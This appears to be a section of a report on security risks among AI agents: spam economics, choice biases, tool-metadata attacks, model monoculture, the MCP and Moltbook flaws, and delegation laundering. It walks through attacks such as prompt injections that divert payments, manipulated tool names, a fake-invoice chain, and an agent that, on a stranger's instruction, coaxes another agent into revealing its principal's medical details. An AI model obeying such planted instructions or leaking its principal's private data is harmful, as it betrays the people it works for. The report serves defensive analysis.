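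Most spam on Moltbook was probably not reciprocal. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites research by Williams and Ferdinand, who found far less reciprocity there than on Reddit or Bluesky and concluded that agents mainly broadcast. *Form Without Function* reports that on 11 and 12 February, agents made up to 148,897 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. With fewer than one comment for every 14 posts, replies can't have sustained the traffic on those days. Floods have therefore been observed on a live service, but most of the evidence for reply loops comes from tests.

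### What it is worth to be chosen

Somebody who sends a message to win business expects to gain

profit per message = p × V − c

where p is the chance that the message leads an agent to choose the sender, V is what the sender earns if that happens, and c is the cost of the message. Sending more messages pays as long as p × V is larger than c.

Suppose a translation agent earns $5 per job and pays a tenth of a cent to write and send a message. If one message in 1,000 wins a job, each message brings in half a cent on average, for a profit of 0.4 cents. A million messages make a profit of $4,000. If reading each message costs the recipient's principal one cent, the million messages cost those principals $10,000, but the translator has no reason to take that into account.

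Email spam shows how small p can be. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy. These led to 28 purchases worth about $2,700 in total, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so such a campaign could be profitable only if sending each email cost even less. An agent that can spend its principal's money without asking may be easier to persuade than a person with a full inbox, which would make p much larger. The sender can also raise p by exploiting how agents choose.

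### The advantage of arriving first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied these choices in a simulated market. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. Each customer required certain items and features. The customer valued an order with all of them at a fixed amount minus the price, and any other order at nothing.

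Every model Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

Even with that smaller difference, a contractor that earns $20 per job would gain about $9 per customer, on average, by replying first instead of third. So it might do better to spend money on replying faster than on improving its work.

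Accepting the first offer saves an agent time and does harm only when a better offer arrives later. The selection rates don't show how often that happened, but a second experiment suggests that agents make worse choices when they have more to consider. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason as little as possible) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses filled the agents' working memory and brought in poor early offers. If so, someone who floods a market with irrelevant listings could harm customers even without making a sale.

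Position in the list mattered less. When three businesses were identical, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B picked the third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. Paying for the top position would not have helped a seller with any of these models.

Such a bias is a flaw in the individual agent, and a tester can find it by giving one agent a list of scripted sellers, but its effect on the market is a population-level flaw. If nearly all customers' agents take the first offer, sellers have to compete on speed, and a seller that takes time to prepare a good offer loses business. These models are all now at least a generation old, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

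### Wording

The market experiment also tested what businesses could gain by adding invented awards, customer numbers or warnings about competitors to their descriptions, or by inserting prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to influence, and prompt injections often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was partly vulnerable to the more aggressive prompt injection.

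A model that resists familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated over coffee beans worth $4 each to the seller. In 1,000 rounds between GPT-5.1 agents without special tactics, neither side made a losing deal. The researchers then used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics for the buyer, such as claiming that its payment algorithm was mathematically unable to offer more. Some sellers then sold below $4. Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training covers tricks that work on people but neglects ones that people would laugh at. A buyer that can easily generate thousands of tactics needs only a few to work, because it loses almost nothing when most of them fail.

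Attackers can influence agents with even less effort through tool descriptions. An agent that needs a weather forecast may have several tools available and choose among them by name and description. *ToolTweak* (2025) presents an automated attack that repeatedly revises both, using feedback from a language model, to make agents choose the attacker's tool more often. In its illustration, agents at first spread their choices across several weather tools, but they choose one of them most of the time after it is renamed "Best-Weather". The attacker doesn't need access to the model's inner workings, and the revised text also works on agents that the attacker never tested. The attacker doesn't have to send any messages either, since every agent that consults the list of tools reads the description.

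*Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) uses a similar method to make agents choose malicious tools. The attack succeeded 81–95% of the time across ten simulated scenarios and leaked private data while barely affecting the agents' main task. The tool descriptions contained no hidden instructions, so a prompt-injection filter would have little to detect. The attack still worked when agents had defensive instructions or selected tools through MCP. Both attacks were experiments, and real tool directories may have reviews, known publishers or human approval that reduce the effect.

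### Where advertising ends

Much of attention arbitrage involves no invented awards or hidden instructions, so it is harder to condemn. Sellers have always tried to be fast, visible and appealing. A restaurant that answers quickly may be better run, and a clear description helps an agent choose the right tool.

Honest advertising gives an agent a reason that its principal would accept. A platform could test for honesty by rewriting every tool's name and description in plain language, keeping the facts, and having agents choose again. If agents choose a tool only when it is called "Best-Weather", they are responding to the name, not to anything useful about the tool.

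Human advertisers also call their products the best, and the law often tolerates such boasts on the assumption that sensible customers ignore them. That assumption fails if agents take the boasts literally. A seller might have picked the name innocently, or might have tested hundreds of names to find one that agents reliably choose. Testing alone doesn't make the seller an attacker, since shops routinely test which version of an advertisement sells more. It seems more reasonable to neutralise the descriptions than to punish every seller whose wording works too well, and to reserve penalties for false claims and harmful tools.

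A completely accurate advertisement can also be spam. The translator above told no lies in its million messages, but it made a million principals pay to read them. If it had instead written to 5,000 agents that had asked for translations, and one in five had hired it, it would have won the same 1,000 jobs at a reading cost of $50 instead of $10,000. The difference is how many recipients had a reason to want the message, and a filter can't determine that by inspecting a single message.

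### Reply and hop limits

A reply limit caps how often each agent can contribute to an exchange. In the smear campaign on Microsoft's platform, 42 agents wrote 299 comments. A limit of three comments per agent would have held them to 126. But it would have cut off an agent trying to answer each accusation, and it would end any negotiation that needs a fourth message from either side. A platform could raise the limit when a principal approves.

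A hop limit restricts how many times agents can pass a message on. If every agent forwards a message to one other, a limit of ten hops allows at most 11 messages, including the original. If every agent forwards it to three others, the same limit allows 88,573. Platforms therefore need to limit recipients as well as hops. The hop limit also has to be high enough for legitimate chains, in which a request may pass from a principal's agent to an orchestrator, a sub-agent and an outside supplier. The platform has to keep the count, because otherwise an agent could reset it by writing a new message instead of forwarding the old one.

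Microsoft Research does not report comparing different settings for these limits. The action limits on its platform stopped the relay, but only after the agents had disclosed private data. A per-account rate limit would have slowed the two flooding accounts on Moltbook, but any per-account limit does little against an operator with many Sybil identities.

For delegation, a framework could refuse to return a task to an agent that is already waiting in the same chain. This would have prevented the crash, but it would also block a helper that needed to ask the first agent a real question. Malla and Siby argue for controls of this general kind because they don't depend on a model detecting the attack.

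### Fees

A fee per message raises c. In the translator example, any fee above 0.4 cents would make the campaign unprofitable. At that rate, an honest agent that sends 500 messages a month would pay about $2 a month. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar measure for email in 1992, which would require senders to perform a small computation for each message.

Like the deposits per account discussed earlier, fees deter fraudsters less than they deter advertisers. A fraudster who takes $500 from one recipient in 10,000 earns five cents per message on average, and a fee high enough to stop this would cost the honest agent $25 a month. A fee may also be too small to matter. The median rating on the Base blockchain cost about a quarter of a cent, and most ratings there still came from suspicious wallets.

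The effect of a fee also depends on who receives it. Paying the recipient compensates it for reading, but two agents that send each other equal numbers of messages would pay nothing overall, so reciprocal spam would be free. Some accounts might also provoke messages to collect the fees. If the platform keeps the money, agents can't cancel their costs this way, but the platform earns more when there is more spam. In an attack like Microsoft's relay, the victims send nearly all the messages and would pay nearly all the fees. Fees are therefore better suited to floods and unwanted advertising than to loops, where a limit is more useful.

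### Random order and independent checks

To remove the reward for speed, a market could collect offers for one minute and show them to the customer's agent in random order. Suppose one of three offers is worth $10 to the customer and the other two are worth $4 each, and the agent always takes the first. The customer gets $4 if a poor offer always arrives first, but $6 on average if the order is random. The agent still isn't comparing the offers, though, and customers in a hurry have to wait.

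Random order also gives sellers a new incentive to submit many offers under different names. A seller that submits eight of ten offers will appear first 80% of the time. To prevent this, the market would have to limit each principal to one offer, which brings back the problem of Sybil identities.

A better remedy is to make agents compare offers by what they contain. Software could put the price, delivery date and required features in a standard table and leave out the sales talk. This works well for goods that are easy to describe, but the table may omit what is unusual about a good offer. It also doesn't show whether the entries are true.

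Somebody has to test a product to find out how well it works. A directory of weather tools could compare each tool's forecasts with the actual weather and rank the tools by accuracy. A $10 test that informed 10,000 choices would cost a tenth of a cent per choice. New tools would go unranked until their results came in, and testing rarely used ones might never justify the expense. If the sellers pay for the tests, the tester has a reason to please them.

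A quality test can still miss a tool that leaks private data. The malicious tools in *Attractive Metadata Attack* did this while letting agents complete their main task almost as well as before, so they could score highly for accuracy. To catch such tools, the directory would also have to check what information each tool requests and where the tool sends it, and repeat the check whenever the tool changes.

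## Monoculture in models, protocols and services

Monoculture is the reliance of many agents on the same model, protocol or service. Attackers exploit it, but it is not an attack in itself. Usually nobody plans it, and companies often have good reasons to choose the same popular products.

How a flaw spreads depends on what the agents share. If they run the same model, an input that fools one will probably fool the others, but the attacker still has to get it to each of them unless the agents pass it on. If they share a protocol, developers may copy the flaw into hundreds of products by building on the same code library. Those products may run on different models, and each needs its own update. If they share a central service, such as a forum or a registry, the attacker can break into it once and reach every agent that depends on it.

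*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) counts systems as a monoculture even if they share only components, such as a dataset. By that definition, two models from competing companies can belong to one monoculture because they learned from the same web pages, and this sharing can be hard to see.

### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose a company has ten agents review every incoming request and lets it through only if at least six find nothing wrong. Each agent misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six miss the same attack is

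Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of ten. This comes to about 0.015%. If all ten agents share one weakness and therefore miss the same attacks, the team misses 10%, and nine of the ten reviewers add nothing.

Real reviewers are likely to be somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of attacks exploit a weakness that all ten reviewers share, and the reviewers' errors on other attacks are independent. Each reviewer still misses 10% of attacks overall, but the team misses slightly more than 2%, over a hundred times the rate for fully independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers with the same weakness can't bring this below 2%.

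An attacker who keeps trying would need, on average, about 6,800 different attacks to get one past the independent reviewers, 50 to get one past the team with the 2% weakness, and ten to get one past identical reviewers. Once it finds an attack that exploits a shared weakness, it can reuse the attack against every company whose reviewers run on the same model. A tester can measure the 10% failure rate with one reviewer, but has to run the same attacks on several to measure how often they fail together.

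Using different models makes agents' errors more independent, which helps when an attacker has to fool most of the group but makes things worse when fooling one agent is enough. For example, if ten agents all know the password to an account, an attacker needs only one of them to reveal it. If each agent independently falls for 10% of attacks, at least one will fall for about 65% of them. If they all fall for the same 10%, the figure stays at 10%.

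### From operating systems to shared algorithms

Security researchers borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied it to Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, by one market estimate. They distinguished spare capacity from diversity. A second computer protects against random breakdowns, because two machines rarely break at the same time. It gives little protection against a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, if both machines have the flaw the worm exploits. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

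Diversity can stop a worm from spreading. Suppose each infected computer contacts three others at random and infects any that run the vulnerable system. If every computer runs that system, each infection causes three more. If there are four equally common systems and the worm works on only one, each infection causes 0.75 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. With two systems the average is 1.5, so the worm keeps spreading. A worm written for two of the four systems would also average 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to a message that persuades agents to forward it, if only some models obey.

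Geer and colleagues were concerned with attacks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list.

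For example, suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whoever hires them. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which a ranking becomes less likely as it puts more pairs in the wrong order, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
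|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both choose it, each is about $300 worse off than if both had kept their human evaluators. The firm that hires second has to use the same mistaken list as the first, whereas a second human evaluator would have given a separate opinion.

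Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. This makes an independent ranking more useful to the second firm than a shared one of the same accuracy. The other is that the second firm does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because that leaves better candidates available.

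The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human and gradually improves it. At some point, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm becomes indifferent between using it too and keeping its human evaluator. Whichever it chooses, the competitor's use of the algorithm leaves it with worse candidates, so both firms would do better if both used human evaluators. If the algorithm improves very slightly beyond this point, both firms will choose it, and both will still be worse off than with human evaluators.

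The theorem shows that sharing does harm at some level of accuracy, not that it usually does. If the algorithm in the example ranked the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) also shows that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. Roughly, this is because a candidate the firm would have hired under the best arrangement is either still available to it or already working for another firm, in which case the value isn't lost. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the total can improve drastically when firms act strategically on a shared ranking instead of following it.

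The limit of one half holds only if the advice is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. The guarantee weakens gradually as the advice becomes more biased, and if the advice can be arbitrarily wrong, the loss has no limit. An attacker who controls the shared ranking can make it as wrong as they like, so the guarantee covers honest mistakes but not sabotage.

### How often different models make the same mistake

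Buying models from several vendors may not protect a company from shared weaknesses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers in multiple-choice tests were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, with 71 models answering about 14,000 questions in one collection and 349 models answering about 12,000 in another.

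When two models in the smaller collection both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. In the other collection, where most questions had nine wrong answers, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points in the first collection and seven in the second. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one Google model and one from the company Writer both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

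These figures are evidence that buying a model from another company adds less diversity than one might expect, but they probably overstate how much models share weaknesses. Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the pattern. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, accurate models will agree on that answer and appear to share an error.

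The 60% figure also can't be used directly in the calculation for the ten reviewers, which needs the rate at which two reviewers miss the same attack. The figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A reviewer that only approves or rejects requests has one way to miss an attack, so two reviewers that both miss it always agree.

Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agents can fail to catch one another's errors. When they used one model to judge another's answers, the judge marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Each judge therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family. A verifier that shares its executor's errors would make the executor look more reliable than it is.

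### Attacks that work on several models

Models' ordinary mistakes are only indirect evidence of how they fail under attack, because an attacker can search for an input that fools several models. If two reviewer models each miss 10% of attacks independently, about one attack in a hundred will fool both, and an attacker with access to both can expect to find one after about 100 attempts.

In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text that overcame the safety training of open models. Many also worked on commercial models that the researchers had not used to develop them. The strings worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's Claude 2, possibly because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, shared training data helped the attack transfer, but all these models are now obsolete.

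Newer results are mixed. The tool descriptions in the *ToolTweak* experiment, described earlier, also influenced agents the attacker had never tested. Malla and Siby's delegation loops crashed agents running on models from two companies but failed on a newer version of one company's model, so a model's version can matter more than its vendor.

### A flaw in MCP's official software

MCP, the standard interface between agents and tools, shows how a flaw can spread through a protocol. Anthropic publishes official development kits in several programming languages that let an agent's software start a tool on the same computer by running a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described products in which outsiders could influence those settings and so run their own commands on the victim's system.

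OX Security counted more than 150 million downloads and 7,000 publicly accessible servers, and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable. It sells protection against such flaws, so it benefits from a large estimate. The download figure is a poor measure of exposure, since one developer may download the same kit many times. An installation is in danger only if somebody untrusted can influence its settings. Abderrahmane Smimite, who used the advisory to audit another product's MCP server, considers the finding narrower than its headline.

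The cases its researchers tested are better evidence. They ran commands on six live services. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that these belonged to companies with paying customers. The researchers also listed ten vulnerable products, only three of which had a patch at the time. One of the ten, the coding tool Windsurf, could be attacked without any action from the user. They also got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 directories of MCP tools, but that weakness lies in how the directories vet submissions, so changing the kits wouldn't fix it.

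Anthropic declined to change the design, calling the behaviour expected and saying that developers are responsible for checking what goes into the settings. That position is defensible, because software that starts tools has to run commands. But it requires every developer to write the same check, and a developer who forgets exposes all of their product's users. OX Security would prefer the kits to accept only approved commands. This would protect products once they adopted the new version, but it might break some that legitimately need other commands.

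### One database behind every account

On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the central database of Moltbook, the forum for AI agents described earlier. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site, whose founder had AI write all the code, lacked the rules that should have restricted access to each record.

The database contained login tokens for about 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages in its name, and the exposed accounts included the most popular ones on the site. Some private messages contained credentials for other services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. The researchers could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions for every agent that read them. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) points out that an agent that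 followed such instructions might misuse its access to its owner's email or files.

Most of the 1.5 million accounts were probably idle. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found only 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in the first 12 days. But a few hijacked accounts could have reached much of the audience, because upvotes were distributed very unequally. The paper measured this inequality at 0.992 on a scale from 0, where every account receives the same number of upvotes, to 1, where one account receives them all.

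Agents' owners could do nothing to prevent this. An attacker could have impersonated even an agent that resisted every prompt injection, because its token was in Moltbook's database. But owners didn't have to install anything to fix the flaw. Moltbook closed the last known hole a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact, although posts remained editable for 75 minutes after the first repair. Wiz considers it an open question whether the posts, votes and karma scores from before the repair are all genuine.

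Geer and colleagues thought that unique, valuable targets were easier to protect than millions of scattered computers, because defenders know where to concentrate their efforts. Moltbook's operators had only one place to defend, but they neglected to secure it.

### The case for uniformity

Moltbook's quick repair is one argument for sharing. The MCP case also supports it, since most of the affected products had no patch while each developer was responsible for a separate fix. A shared standard also receives more scrutiny. Suppose ten protocols each start with ten flaws, and each has one auditor who finds half of them. Every agent is then exposed to five flaws. If every agent used one protocol and all ten auditors examined it independently, the expected number left would be 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01.

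However, the auditors would have to be independent. If they all relied on the same model and it could never detect one of the ten flaws, that flaw would survive all ten audits. Agents would still be exposed to far fewer flaws than with separate protocols, but the remaining one could affect every agent on the same day. A hospital might therefore prefer a higher average rate of failure if it meant some of its agents would always keep working.

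Translating between separate protocols also introduces errors. For example, one protocol might let a principal authorise purchases of up to $100, while another can only allow or forbid purchases. A program that translates between them has to either block legitimate purchases or drop the limit. If both sides used the first protocol, the limit would still apply.

These arguments apply better to protocols than to models. Two agents need a common protocol to communicate, but a verifier doesn't need to run on the same model as its executor. Sharing a model mainly saves money and effort.

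### Which differences help

A company that wants diverse models should test how often they fail together, because models from different vendors can share training data. Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10% of attacks, and reviewer C misses 15%. If 8% of attacks get past both A and B, but only 2% get past both A and C, then C is the better partner for A when either reviewer can block a request, even though C is worse alone. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share errors, so a company that buys the two most accurate models could easily end up with a pair like A and B. Any pair in which either reviewer can block a request will also block more honest requests than one reviewer would, because either can raise a false alarm.

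A second check that works differently should help more than a second model. An agent might read an invoice and judge whether it looks genuine, while ordinary software compares the bank account on it with the one the supplier registered. An attacker who finds wording that fools every language model still can't change the registered account that way. The comparison fails if the attacker has tampered with the supplier register, and somebody has to handle suppliers that really change banks.

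Vendors can also add variety inside a uniform product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft decided to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms, a change that Geer took as vindication. Scrambling arranges the program differently in each computer's memory, so an attack that expects code at a fixed location usually fails, while users and developers still have one standard system. Software might protect agents in a similar way by rewording incoming text differently for each of them before the model reads it. That could disrupt attacks that depend on an exact string of characters, but an attack that relies on a persuasive story would probably survive.

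## Delegation laundering

In delegation laundering, an attacker passes a request through other agents to make it look authorised. The agents that carry it out have real permissions and are led to use them on the wrong person's behalf, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a password or forge a signature.

### The confused deputy

This weakness is older than AI agents. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called a program in this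 position a confused deputy.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) reduces the confused deputy case to four conditions. The user lacks a permission, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the permission because of that request. None requires malice, so a user can also create a confused deputy by mistyping a file name.

The classic remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. If users had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, nobody without access to the billing records could have made the compiler write to them.

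A tester could reproduce Hardy's case with one program and one user, so it isn't a population-level attack. Many prompt injections create simple confused-deputy problems like this one, in which one agent uses its access to its principal's files on behalf of an outsider.

### What a chain of agents adds

When agents hand work to one another, permissions can go astray in three more ways.

An agent widens the scope of access when it passes on a whole credential for a job that needs only some of the credential's permissions. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password or a signed token. An assistant with full access to an email account might give a sub-agent the account's token so that the sub-agent can find one message. The sub-agent can then also send and delete messages, and so can anyone who takes control of it.

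When an agent rewrites a request in its own words, the request no longer shows where it came from. The next agent sees a request from a fellow agent and can't tell that a stranger started it.

The purpose drifts when each step follows the rules but the combined result does not. For example, a manufacturer might let its agents read suppliers' invoices and write to suppliers. One agent lists what each supplier charges. Another asks every supplier to match the lowest price and attaches the list as evidence. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the manufacturer never meant to show its suppliers one another's prices. Unlike the operator in the espionage campaign described earlier, who deliberately split up a harmful task, the principal here has a harmless aim that the agents stop following.

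### A fake invoice, hop by hop

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a request to summarise invoices ends in an unauthorised action, such as a payment.

| Step | What happens | What the next party sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A principal asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox | A task that requires only reading |
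| 2 | The orchestrator opens a message from an outsider | Text that looks like part of the job |
| 3 | Instructions in the message ask for a payment | A request with no clear author |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent and leaves out the read-only limit | A payment request from a colleague |
| 5 | The sub-agent calls the payment tool | A valid credential and a complete order |
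| 6 | The payment service confirms the credential and pays | Nothing that connects the payment to the outsider |

Steps 2 and 3 are an ordinary prompt injection. If the orchestrator can only read the inbox, the attack is population-level, because the attacker also needs to use the finance sub-agent's permission to pay. If the orchestrator also held the payment credential, a tester could reproduce the whole attack with one agent.

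Two things go wrong at step 4. The scope widens from reading to paying, and the outsider's involvement is no longer visible. The payment service still follows its own rules, since it confirms that the caller is a finance agent and that finance agents may pay.

The example would become a case of drifting purpose if the principal had asked the agents to summarise the invoices and pay the genuine ones. Paying would then be within their permissions. The agents would have to recognise that this invoice was fake, because a permission check could not detect it.

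### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink but never grow as agents pass it on. Let C₀ be the set of actions that the principal authorises and C₁, C₂ and so on the sets that travel with each later handover. The agent at hop n may take an action for this request only if the action belongs to

C₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

which is the set of actions that every grant in the chain includes. In the invoice example, C₀ contains reading the inbox and writing a summary. It doesn't contain paying, so no later agent may pay for this request. The finance sub-agent's own permission to pay doesn't count, because it didn't come from the principal's request.

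Now suppose the principal allows reading and payments of up to $500, but the orchestrator gives a sub-agent permission only to read. If the sub-agent then tells a third agent that it may pay up to $500, the intersection still contains only reading. The third agent needs a new grant from the orchestrator before it can pay, even though the principal allows such payments, so legitimate work is sometimes delayed.

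*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other limits a grant can carry: a maximum number of handovers, an expiry time, a condition such as a region, and a requirement that several principals approve. It also notes that restricting what an agent can reach is easier than restricting everything it might do. For example, a company can keep an agent out of the payroll folder fairly easily, but it would struggle to list every harmful way to use an inbox.

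Attenuation limits an agent's permissions but doesn't ensure that the agent is competent, so an agent that resists manipulation well might still pass a delicate job to one that doesn't. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) calls this "tier laundering" and proposes to rate a delegation chain no higher than its weakest member. Three agents rated 4, 2 and 3 could then together take only jobs open to an agent rated 2.

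### When an agent may do what its user can't

The intersection rule would forbid a lot of legitimate work if applied too literally. For example, a payment gateway moves money between banks for shoppers who can't do so themselves. By Hardy's pattern, the gateway looks like a confused deputy, since it acts on the shopper's request using a permission the shopper lacks.

Gallo resolves this with the idea of "authority to cause". The starting set C₀ contains whatever the requester has the right to bring about, including through others, and not only what the requester could do directly. Three actions by the gateway test the definition:

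- A shopper buys a $30 book, and the gateway transfers $30 from the shopper's account. The shopper had the right to cause this payment, so the transfer is legitimate.
- The gateway adds the sale to its own fraud statistics. This is the gateway's own housekeeping, and the shopper's permissions don't matter.
- The shopper enters another customer's account as the source of the money. The gateway may be able to debit that account, but the shopper had no right to cause it. This is Hardy's billing file again.

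The definition gives the right answer each time, but somebody has to translate "buy this book for $30" into the bank's operations. If the translation keeps the payment but drops the amount, a checker would also accept a transfer of $30,000. Gallo treats the translation as given and counts a careless one as a policy error, not a failure of the model. That is reasonable in a proof, but the shopper can still lose money through such an error.

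Gallo also proves that a system can't combine three things: checks based only on whether an agent holds a permission, agents that hold their own permissions in addition to those that come with a request, and safety from confused deputies. Suppose the finance sub-agent has its own permission to pay invoices, and it receives identical payment requests, one from the finance manager and one that began with an outsider. A check based only on the sub-agent's permission must treat both requests the same way, so it either blocks the manager's request or allows the outsider's. Agents without their own permissions would be impractical, so Gallo wants the check to depend on where the request came from.

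Gallo shows that under that rule, a confused deputy can't occur in any valid chain. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the record of what caused what. It also doesn't specify when an agent may start a new chain in its own name. The finance sub-agent could mistake the outsider's request for its own routine work. The chain would then begin with the sub-agent, which has permission to pay, so the payment would pass the check. Gallo acknowledges this gap and leaves it to future work. The gap matters a great deal for AI agents because when an agent rewrites a request in its own words, the request looks as if it originated with the agent.

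### A stranger's request in a colleague's words

Microsoft Research staged an attack of this kind on its internal platform, where an agent called Bob held sensitive details about its principal. The attacker sent one message to another agent, Charlie, and never contacted Bob. In the message, the attacker said that Charlie was Bob's onboarding buddy and should ask about Bob's setup and report back.

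Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, and told Bob, "I've been paired with you as an onboarding buddy". Charlie didn't say who had paired them, so Bob may well have assumed that the platform had. Over five messages, Bob revealed a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. Charlie passed them on to the attacker. Charlie's principal didn't know that the agent was working for a stranger.

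The attack needed only one intermediary. Elsewhere on the platform, agents gave the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages. Some also forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted.

Microsoft Research reports the questionnaire as a single episode, without a success rate. It doesn't say whether Bob would have answered the attacker directly. Bob might have, since other agents on the platform gave private information to the three false auditors. To test this, researchers could send Bob the same questions from Charlie and from an unknown account.

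The attack also avoided the point where systems usually check permissions. A payment service can require proof of authority before processing a payment, but Bob already had the private details and only wrote messages, which it could do at any time. To apply the intersection rule here, software outside the model would have to label the details as private and check every outgoing message for them, including paraphrases.

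### What common tools leave out

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined whether popular tools for building agents would contain an attacker who fully controlled a model's output. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent on LangGraph, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and studied the MCP specification. Of the eight protections they looked for, three are especially relevant to laundering: every action must trace back to permission granted by a human, each handover must only be able to narrow permissions, and software outside the model must decide what an agent may do.

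LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided none of the eight by default. MCP provided some, most of them only partially. For example, each of its tokens works with only one server and expires quickly. But MCP doesn't narrow permissions at each handover or keep a record that spans several agents.

These tools don't claim to manage permissions, and a company that uses them may have added its own controls. So the analysis is good evidence of what developers have to build themselves, but it doesn't estimate how many finished products are vulnerable. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping group of tools.

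Dantuluri and Sundi report that Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Such a server can't verify whom a caller is acting for, although some of these servers may offer only public information, which needs no protection. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a common standard for giving apps limited access to an account, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

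Commercial cloud products for running agents go further. Surapani and colleagues describe controls from Amazon, Google and Microsoft that restrict which tools or services an agent can use. But the service at the end of the chain receives the agent's identity, not the limits the human set. In the invoice example, it would still receive a valid credential from a finance agent.

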